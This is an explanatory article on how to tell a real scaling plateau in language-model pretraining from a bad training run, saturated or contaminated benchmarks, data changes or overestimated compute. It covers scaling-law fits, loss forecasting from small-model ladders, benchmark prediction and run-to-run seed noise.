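# Telling a real scaling plateau apart from a bad training run or saturated benchmarks

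## What would count as a scaling plateau?

A scaling plateau is a lasting shortfall in AI models' results compared with what the earlier trend predicts for the same increase in scale. The term is mostly used for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. For years, developers have relied on a pattern in which models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) and more training text predict text better, by an amount that can be estimated beforehand. If that pattern failed, spending ten times as much on the next model would make far less sense. It is hard to tell whether it has failed, because a disappointing model can have several causes, and most of them look alike from outside.

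### Pretraining, loss and compute

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is the base model. Everything developers do to it afterwards is post-training, mainly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks with scorable answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says roughly that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it.

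The standard measure of pretraining is loss. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability measures how well it predicted the word. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text. Researchers compute it on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well from memory. Some publications instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent. "Log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

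Scale usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. This is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

### The law and its built-in diminishing returns

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of these quantities. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted this to the final losses:

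L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor could not know for certain which word a writer will choose next, and E measures that uncertainty. It is a property of the text, so no amount of scale removes it. The second term is the loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the loss from training on only D tokens, and it shrinks with more data. Together, the last two terms make up the reducible loss.

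The formula's shape is what matters here. Its constants are a historical reference point, unsuitable for forecasting a current model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports an attempt to replicate the fit, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates beyond its data.

With a fixed compute budget C, more parameters mean fewer training tokens, so one split between them minimizes loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this split by replacing the token count D with C/6N, differentiating the loss with respect to the parameter count N, and setting the result to zero. At the optimum, a times the parameter term equals b times the data term, where a and b are the exponents of those terms. Both terms therefore shrink in proportion to C raised to the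 power −ab/(a+b). With the published constants, that exponent is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.154. Ten raised to that power is about 0.70, so each tenfold increase in optimally allocated compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

Thirty percent of a shrinking quantity is itself a shrinking quantity. Here is what the formula gives at the best split for each budget:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold |
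|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.639 | 2.329 | – |
| 10²² | 0.449 | 2.139 | 0.190 |
| 10²³ | 0.315 | 2.005 | 0.134 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1.911 | 0.094 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.845 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 1.799 | 0.046 |

The scaling law holds exactly in every row of this table, yet the last tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by only a quarter as much as the first. Anyone who plotted total loss against compute would see the curve level off towards 1.69 and might well call it a plateau.

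Diminishing returns have been part of scaling from the start, so they don't show a plateau on their own. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note, rightly argues that complaints about them are meaningful only if results are worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. On a plot of log reducible loss against log compute, the power law is a straight line sloping down. A plateau is a stretch where the measured points leave that line and stay above it.

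The definition compares results at a given increase in scale, but most public charts do not show scale. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits the losses of OpenAI base models against release dates. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The slow stretch could mean that scaling reduced loss only a little in those years, or that OpenAI did not scale much, and it is impossible to tell which from dates alone. Raschka welcomed the chart but wanted the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

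(A reader who compares numbers may notice that OpenAI's recent losses, around 0.9, lie well under the "irreducible" 1.69. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase, and code is more predictable than the mixture of web pages, books and news that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Each body of text has its own floor.)

### Loss, test scores and usefulness

People who say that progress has stalled may be talking about loss, scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), or how useful the model is for work. November 2024 press reports of a slowdown set off a debate in which all three came up. They are related, but any one of them can stall while another improves.

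Pretraining loss can stay flat while capability scores rise. The clearest cases come from figures Anthropic published in response to OpenAI's publication. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. The article's figures, as tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single capability score from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, so loss alone would show no progress between them, but they score 127 and 142.5.

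Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this for models whose parameters anyone can download. Across 19 reasoning models (models post-trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the ECI score rose by about 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base-model loss, roughly half the rate of the best open models overall. The sample is small, and Ivanov doubts how well the result carries over to the closed laboratories, but half is a lot of progress not to show up in a loss curve. The result also fits the timing in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models.

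Conversely, GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower AECI (137 against 149). This is not a fair test of pretraining, because o3 had far more RL training on problem-solving. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, which did not have that kind of training. More recently, the two measures have diverged on a larger scale. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss data break from trend while two combined capability scores do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

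Scores on a single test track loss even less closely, and can fall when a model improves overall. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to check its scaling law, had a lower loss than its predecessor Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large public text collection. It also averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, more than seven points better than Gopher. But it scored lower than Gopher in college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (38.6% against 43%).

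Usefulness is the hardest of the three to measure, and the evidence is mostly impressions. *On GPT-4.5*, a review written when the model was released, says the available tests were even less helpful than usual. It credits the model with better verbal intelligence, more detailed knowledge and better taste in writing, but advises against using it for code or for problems that need a reasoning model. A programmer and a novelist who tried GPT-4.5 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether scaling had stalled, and neither would have measured the loss that the scaling law predicts.

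### Five ways to get a flat curve

Suppose a new model is reportedly much larger than the last, but its scores are barely higher. At least five explanations fit. Three pieces of evidence distinguish them: the loss on an unchanged held-out text, the results on fresh tests, and what would happen if the developer ran the training again. Fresh tests have questions that were written after the training data were gathered and are hard enough that no model is near full marks. In the table, "above the curve" means worse than the scaling law predicts.

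| Explanation | Loss on the same held-out text | Fresh tests | A rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shortfall | Above the curve, even with compute counted correctly | Smaller gain than equal steps in scale used to bring | Same shortfall, even after engineers have looked for faults |
| Bad run | Above the curve | Smaller gain | Back on the curve once engineers fix the fault |
| Saturated or distorted test | On the curve | The usual gain appears | Same loss, and the old test stays flat |
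| Changed data | Better on some kinds of text, worse on others | Uneven gains across subjects | The old data bring back the old pattern |
| Smaller increase in scale | On the curve for the real compute, above it for the assumed compute | Modest gain, in line with the real compute | No change at the same compute; the expected gain at the larger |

The column on fresh tests compares models with similar post-training. This matters because a developer can get good scores from a weak base model by adding a lot of RL, which would hide a real shortfall in pretraining from anyone who looks only at finished products.

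A true shortfall is possible. No theorem guarantees that exponents fitted on small models hold for large ones, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature in the relation between compute and the best achievable loss within their own runs. Unlike the other explanations, a true shortfall remains after researchers count the compute correctly, change the test and carefully retrain the model.

A bad training run can finish without crashing but with a higher loss than it should have, which is also what a plateau looks like. One possible cause is a poorly planned learning rate, the size of each parameter adjustment. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and they have to decide in advance how long the decline will take. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning the decline for a run more than 25% longer than the real one leaves the model clearly worse.

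The fault can lie in the recipe, the full set of choices behind a run, in which case an exact repeat will reproduce it. Many developers shared such a fault for a while. Earlier scaling research had recommended spending most of a tenfold increase in compute on model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, and many developers stayed near 300 billion tokens while their models grew. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, while Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens. By the 2022 formula, the second model, with 2.7 times the compute, has a reducible loss only about 4% lower. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the same increase in compute would have lowered it by 14%. An observer in 2021 could have plotted such models and seen a convincing plateau. Chinchilla then used Gopher's compute budget to train a model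 a quarter of the size on over four times the tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation. The table refers to fixing the fault because a rerun that changes nothing can rule out bad luck but not a bad recipe.

A test can mislead because it is saturated or distorted. It is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and differ by no more than chance, which leaves a better model no room to score higher. It is distorted when something other than ability changes the score. The cause is usually contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Contamination can hide progress as well as inflate it. If the older model had seen the answers and the newer one had not, the newer one will look only slightly better or no better at all. In both cases, loss on clean text keeps falling as predicted, so a faulty test is the easiest explanation for a developer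 to check. Outsiders can also check it by writing new questions.

Changes in data make it harder to compare models' losses. A model that trains on more code and less ordinary prose may predict code better and prose worse, so the comparison depends on which held-out text the developer picked. Changing the held-out text between models is worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to C4, a collection of web pages, and found an irreducible loss of about 1.87 instead of 1.69. That difference is nearly as large as the improvement from the first tenfold step in the table of losses above. The way software splits text into tokens also affects the loss, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

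The last explanation gets less attention than it should. Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a model, so they guess, often from the developer's spending or its data centres. If they assume a tenfold increase and the truth is threefold, they will expect a 30% cut in reducible loss when the law predicts only 16%, and will mistake the difference for a shortfall. These guesses probably run high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, and that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up quickly, which would produce a long flat stretch and a sudden drop with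 no change in the law. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

Even a correct compute figure can mislead if the developer was not aiming for the lowest loss. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than would minimize loss for the compute used, because a small model is cheap to run for millions of users. By the 2022 constants, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens ends up with the loss that a well-allocated run would reach with half the compute. This choice places the model above the curve on a chart of loss against compute.

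Of the three kinds of evidence, the rerun would be the most conclusive, but it is also the least available. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically afford to train their largest models only once. Companies have loss figures and compute records but seldom publish them, so outsiders are left with test scores, which are the worst evidence for telling a true shortfall from a bad run. The causes can also occur together. If a model were trained with a mediocre recipe, on somewhat less compute than rumoured, and scored on a nearly saturated benchmark, the result would look very much like the end of scaling.

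## How is the result of a large run predicted, and how far can the prediction be trusted?

Judging whether a large model falls short of the trend requires a forecast made beforehand. Developers make one using a scaling ladder, a series of small models that share one recipe and differ only in scale. They fit a scaling law to the ladder, extend it to the compute of the large run, and compare the predicted loss with the actual loss. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate, but a scaling law that fits the small models just as well can give a badly wrong forecast. A miss may therefore come from the forecast rather than from scaling itself.

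### Building the ladder

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open ladder in detail. The ladder has models of six sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens.

Much of the work is tuning the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its parameters), because their best values change with scale. If a developer keeps the settings that suit the smallest model, the larger models in the ladder come out worse than they should, and the fitted curve is too shallow. Ajroldi and colleagues therefore tried at least 15 combinations of the two for each model size and amount of data. They found that the best learning rate falls with model size N, roughly as N^−0.42, and that the best batch size rises with the amount of data D, roughly as D^0.46. They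 kept the 1.7-billion-parameter model out of these fits as a test. The predicted learning rates were off by 28% on average and the predicted batch sizes by 10%, and all the measured best values fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

The small runs also have to include the final stage of training, in which the learning rate is lowered. This stage reduces the loss by an amount that depends on the model, the data and both settings, so losses from runs without it would not lie a fixed distance above those from finished runs. Skipping it would save a lot of money, since the runs that included it took up about 79% of the compute in this project.

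Once the ladder is complete, the developer uses software to find the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The developer then enters the planned run's model size and amount of data into the formula to predict its loss.

### Forecasts that came true

The best-known case is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models that used the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, with high accuracy. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of its partial results. But it published the prediction only after GPT-4 was finished, and a company has little reason to publicise a failed forecast. The report also limits the power law to "properly-trained" models, which is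 sensible but means that a miss could be due to a bad run as easily as a plateau.

Marin, an open research project, published its forecast before the run. Its Delphi ladder of models extends from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the forecast for the largest run (25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens) was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 300 times less compute than the run.

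A forecast's error looks small as a percentage of total loss because most of that loss is irreducible. By the 2022 formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, an error of 0.2% of total loss is about 3% of the improvement from a tenfold increase in training compute to 10²³ FLOP, and about 8% of the improvement from a tenfold increase to 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecast with that error is still easily accurate enough to detect a serious shortfall.

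Marin's next run reached a lower loss than forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for any one token. Beating the forecast is not a sign of a plateau, but it is a reminder that runs deviate from forecasts for ordinary reasons.

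A good ladder does not guarantee a good forecast either. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several predictions of the loss for seven large Delphi runs, at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average. A standard fit of the 2022 formula to 81 smaller Delphi runs was off by 0.149. That error is larger than the 0.134 drop in loss that the 2022 constants give for the step from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, though the comparison is rough because the two losses come from different texts. The most accurate method used a machine-learning model to correct the standard fit's errors, but its average error still grew from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

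### Two fits of the same data

The 2022 formula itself has had this trouble. Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI, who re-fitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from a published chart, reading the compute and size of each model from the position of its dot and the loss from its colour. With 240 of these points they obtained

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

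The new floor is higher than the published 1.69, and both new exponents are larger. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which was odd because Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, and their two other methods supported that choice. The new constants also give about 20.

The original article rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, its code averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them, and the fitting software stopped before finding the best constants. A lead author has confirmed this.

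The early stop also produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times wider. They calculate that the original precision would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

The two formulas differ little at the scale of the original experiments, but the difference grows with compute. At 10²² FLOP, with the best split between parameters and data, the published constants give a loss of 2.139 and the new ones 2.141. At 10²⁶ FLOP, they give 1.799 and 1.880. (With the unrounded original constants, the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.09 instead.) If a developer relied on the published formula and the new one was right, a good run at 10²⁶ FLOP would end with the loss the developer had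 expected from a run 37 times smaller. The error in the forecast would look like a plateau.

### A small error over a factor of 1,000

A simpler calculation shows the effect of an error in the exponent alone. It assumes a ladder that ends at 10²³ FLOP with a reducible loss of 0.315, and a planned run with 1,000 times as much compute. It also assumes that the floor is known exactly and that the true exponent is 0.154, as in the published formula. If the fitted exponent is too large by δ, the forecast for the reducible loss is too low by a factor of 1,000^δ. The last column compares the forecast error with 0.046, the true reduction in loss from the final tenfold increase in compute.

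| Fitted exponent | Forecast reducible loss at 10²⁶ FLOP | Actual loss minus forecast | Miss as a share of the last tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 (correct) | 0.109 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.164 | 0.102 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.020 | 44% |
| 0.204 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 69% |

With an exponent of 0.184, the forecast misses the total loss by only about 1%, but nearly half of the benefit of the last tenfold increase seems to have disappeared. An error of 0.03 in the exponent is realistic, since the two Chinchilla fits imply exponents of 0.154 and 0.178 even though they are based on hundreds of runs. In a real fit, the estimated loss floor also changes, which can offset the error or add to it.

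### Why equally good fits disagree

Besiroglu and colleagues found a mistake, but careful fitting would not remove the whole problem. *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, found that researchers vary widely in the formula they fit, the measure of error, the software and its starting values, and that they often fail to report these choices. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) cite this survey in *Ambiguous Fits* and measure how much such choices can matter.

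They applied the standard fitting procedure to four ladders from the literature, including the Chinchilla data, Delphi and Meta's Llama 3. For each ladder, they searched for other sets of constants that fitted the small runs at least as well, then extended all the curves to 300 times the ladder's largest compute. For the same loss, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one, depending on the ladder. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure fails to find the best fit. But on an artificial ladder, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed 75-fold in the compute they required.

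These factors correspond to small differences in loss, because the curve is so flat at large scale. By the published 2022 constants, raising compute 14-fold from 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the total loss by about 0.05, or 3%. Marin could therefore predict the loss so well despite the ambiguity. But the ambiguity is very large when measured in compute, which is the measure that matters to anyone who complains that a company spent ten times more and got nothing for it.

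The design of the ladder can make matters worse. Many developers give every model in it the same number of training tokens per parameter, say k, so that D = kN. The formula then becomes

L = E + A/N^a + B/(k^b N^b).

The exponents a and b are usually close. If they were equal, the last two terms would merge into (A + B/k^a)/N^a, and the data would determine only the sum in the brackets, so many combinations of A and B would fit equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the fit numerically unstable. The forecast may still be fine for a large model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. It is much less reliable for a small model trained on far more text per parameter, which many companies now build.

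Error bars do not reliably reflect any of this. The usual formulas assume that the chosen curve is correct and that deviations from it are normally distributed. In a simulation, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (*Conformalized Scaling Laws*) found that the resulting intervals are too narrow when the forecast goes beyond the range of the data. So a result outside a published 95% interval is weaker evidence of a plateau than it would be if the interval were wide enough.

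### Floors and bends

The prediction depends as much on the shape of the fitted curve as on its constants. The simplest shape is a power law with no irreducible loss, or floor, which is a straight line on a plot of log loss against log compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports fits to GPT-4's published curve with and without a floor. Without one, the exponent is 0.067 and the fit explains 96% of the variance. With a floor of 0.92 bits per word, the exponent is 0.120 and the fit explains 99.99%. If GPT-4's compute rose another thousandfold, the first fit would predict a 37% fall in the total loss, while the second would predict a 56% fall in only the loss above the floor.

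In GPT-4's case the data covered about ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the better version was obvious. A narrower range gives much less guidance. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) includes a test on Pythia, an open family of models, that uses both versions to predict the losses of larger models from five small ones. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the version without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on the larger models from about 22% to 6% on one set of Pythia models and to 10% on the other. A forecaster who left out the floor would have seen the larger models fall short of the predictions by growing amounts, and might have concluded that scaling had reached a plateau.

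A floor accounts for only one kind of curvature. The slope itself may change at some scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, call this a structural break, following *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) by Caballero and colleagues, who proposed a formula for such curves. With a single bend, the reducible loss is

b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

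Here d is the compute at which the curve bends, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Well below d, the expression in the large brackets is almost exactly 1, leaving an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. If c₁ is negative, the curve flattens into a true plateau.

If the earlier example had a bend at 10²⁵ FLOP that halved the exponent from 0.154 to 0.077, with f set to 1, the bend would raise the loss at 10²³ FLOP, where the ladder ends, by about 0.0002. That is too small to detect. When *Meta Models* predicted the loss at each compute budget in the small Delphi runs from the other budgets, the average error was 0.0044. At 10²⁶ FLOP the bend would raise the loss by 0.022, almost the same gap that a fitted exponent of 0.184 produced without a bend. Researchers therefore cannot rule out the bend using the small runs, or distinguish it from a slightly wrong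 exponent using a single large run. They need several large runs at different scales to see whether the gap grows gradually or starts at a particular point.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Public claims of a plateau usually rest on benchmark scores, which are much harder to forecast than loss. Small models often get nearly every question in a difficult test wrong, which leaves no trend to extend. The usual remedy is a two-stage forecast:

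bits per byte = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

accuracy = σ(b₁ · bits per byte + b₀)

Bits per byte is a form of loss that does not depend on how the tokenizer splits text. Here researchers measure it on the correct answers, where it can improve steadily in small models long before they get any answers right. The function σ, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, converts this loss into a score.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested the method on Delphi and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Delphi's largest model solves about a quarter of them. With both stages fitted only to the small models, the forecast stayed near zero at every scale and was wrong by 16 to 24 percentage points, because the S-curve had only near-zero scores to learn from. Marin avoids this by fitting the second stage to stronger models from other developers. When van Adrichem and colleagues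 did the same, the S-curve fitted well, but small errors in bits per byte became large errors in the score, because the largest Delphi model lies near the steepest part of the curve. And a developer at the frontier, whose planned model is supposed to beat everything available, has no stronger models to borrow.

Scores on many tasks do not follow a smooth curve. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss in only 18 of them (39%). In the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. They counted improvement as smooth and predictable if the scores closely fit a straight line after a simple transformation, so a better formula might predict some of the sudden jumps.

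Small changes in the set-up also changed the results. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, but the studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, models trained on two web collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but one collection seemed far better when they measured loss on computer code. In another case, a trend disappeared because the models' losses were too close together, which may well also be true of successive frontier models.

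Later work is more optimistic about prediction under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) accepts that results for individual tasks are mixed, but cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenization. This would explain some of the disorder that Lourie and colleagues found, but it is of little use to outsiders because companies change their data with nearly every model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the difficulty of predicting task scores to averaging losses over all tokens, which hides changes in the few that matter for a task. It proposes a neural network that predicts scores from the individual token losses.

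Predictions of benchmark scores also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller Pythia models to predict how often the 12-billion-parameter model would solve benchmark problems. The predictions were useful if the largest of the smaller models was within a factor of about 100 of the target model's compute. When the gap was wider, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The factor of 10,000 used for GPT-4 is fine for predicting loss but, by this standard, far too large for most benchmark scores.

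A nearly constant score among small models can result from opposing trends that help predict how larger models will score. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in several tests by difficulty and compared 56 models. With increasing size, models at first did better on the easy questions and worse on the hard ones, so the total score barely changed. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't" flow, and small models tended to choose the answer that would be right without the negation. Wu and Lo extended the curves for easy and hard questions separately, which predicted the later rise in the total score better than a single S-curve did.

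Van Adrichem and colleagues' method gives the most accurate forecasts of Delphi's scores. They gradually make the test easier, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, until even small models score above zero. They then fit one surface to accuracy as a function of compute and the amount of help, and use it to predict a large model's score without help. In the best version, a stronger model that can see the solution influences the choice of each token. This version, fitted only to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within three points. A standard curve's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

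Even this method is less accurate with only one run at each scale. When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several runs at each scale, the mean error on Delphi was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points for a single run at each.

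## How much do two runs of the same recipe differ?

Averaging several runs at each scale improved van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts because the result of any one run is partly luck. If a developer trained a large model twice with the same recipe, one model would come out slightly better than the other, so a disappointing result could in principle be bad luck. Reruns of small models suggest that luck changes the loss very little. It changes scores on single benchmarks far more, sometimes by about as much as doubling the training compute would.

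### Where the noise comes from

Training software uses random numbers to set each parameter's starting value (initialisation) and the order in which the model reads the training text. The seed, which is the random generator's starting number, determines both. Researchers can therefore change only the seed and measure how much the results vary. This variation is called seed noise.

To measure it on a benchmark, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, first average each run's score over its last few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If M₁ to M_R are these averages for R runs, then

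seed noise = SD(M₁, …, M_R)

where SD is the standard deviation. They use the same formula for data-order noise, but with runs that share their starting values and differ only in the order of the text.

Scores also wobble within a single run. Each adjustment of the parameters helps with some questions and hurts with others, so two checkpoints saved shortly after one another can get different scores. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models covered a range of 1.7 percentage points. If m₁ to mₙ are the scores of the last n checkpoints and m̄ is their mean, then

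checkpoint noise = √[Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1)] / m̄

The last source of noise is the test itself, which contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, and the test has n of them, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 90% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with 198 questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points either way. Two such scores from separate sets of questions could differ by 6 points even if the models were equally able. In practice both models answer the same questions, which cancels some of this error.

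A longer test reduces sampling error but does little to reduce the noise from training. Heineman and colleagues used software to generate a multiple-choice test with about 33,000 questions, and it had the highest checkpoint noise of the six tests they compared. A sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions, had less checkpoint noise. The error bar most publications print next to a score covers only the choice of questions, so it can leave out the larger part of the uncertainty.

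### What reruns have shown

Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds. At the best settings, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027. They calculated how much of this came from the held-out text by dividing the spread of losses across passages by the square root of the number of passages. With 204,800 passages, that contribution was about 0.0006, so nearly all of the variation came from the seed. Seed noise was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes.

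Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found somewhat more noise in models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 (about 0.2% of the loss) when they varied both initialisation and data order, 0.0076 when they varied only initialisation and 0.0072 when they varied only data order. If the two effects were independent and additive, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. The lower measured figure may be due to chance, because each standard deviation comes from only five models and the 95% interval around 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024. Their project is about training on a small collection of text many times over, which is not how developers usually pretrain, and this may be why the noise is higher than in Ajroldi and colleagues' runs.

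This noise is small, but it also affects scaling-law fits. When Kim and colleagues repeated one of their fits with three seeds, the estimated loss of an infinitely large model changed by up to 0.02.

Benchmark scores vary much more between runs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared architectures at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a common scale for academic work, and found that changing only the random seed could move accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many published improvements at this scale are about 2 points. Allen-Zhu considered such comparisons so unreliable that he built artificial tasks to replace them.

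*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 different text collections, with three complete runs for each. On most tasks, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points for some collections. Typical noise is lower, because 2 points is the top of the range, and the largest of 25 estimates will tend to be too high when each is based on three runs.

Averaging over many tests reduces the variation between runs further. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), three seeds of models with 1.34 billion parameters gave standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.56 points on the average of a group of tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy, but they often got different questions right.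 On two science tests, the agreement between their individual answers was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The largest differences come from a study of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks interpreting small differences between versions of their training data before they repeated one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. That 7.7-point range is about twice the sampling error they give for a test of this length, which is ±3.4 points. It was also wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

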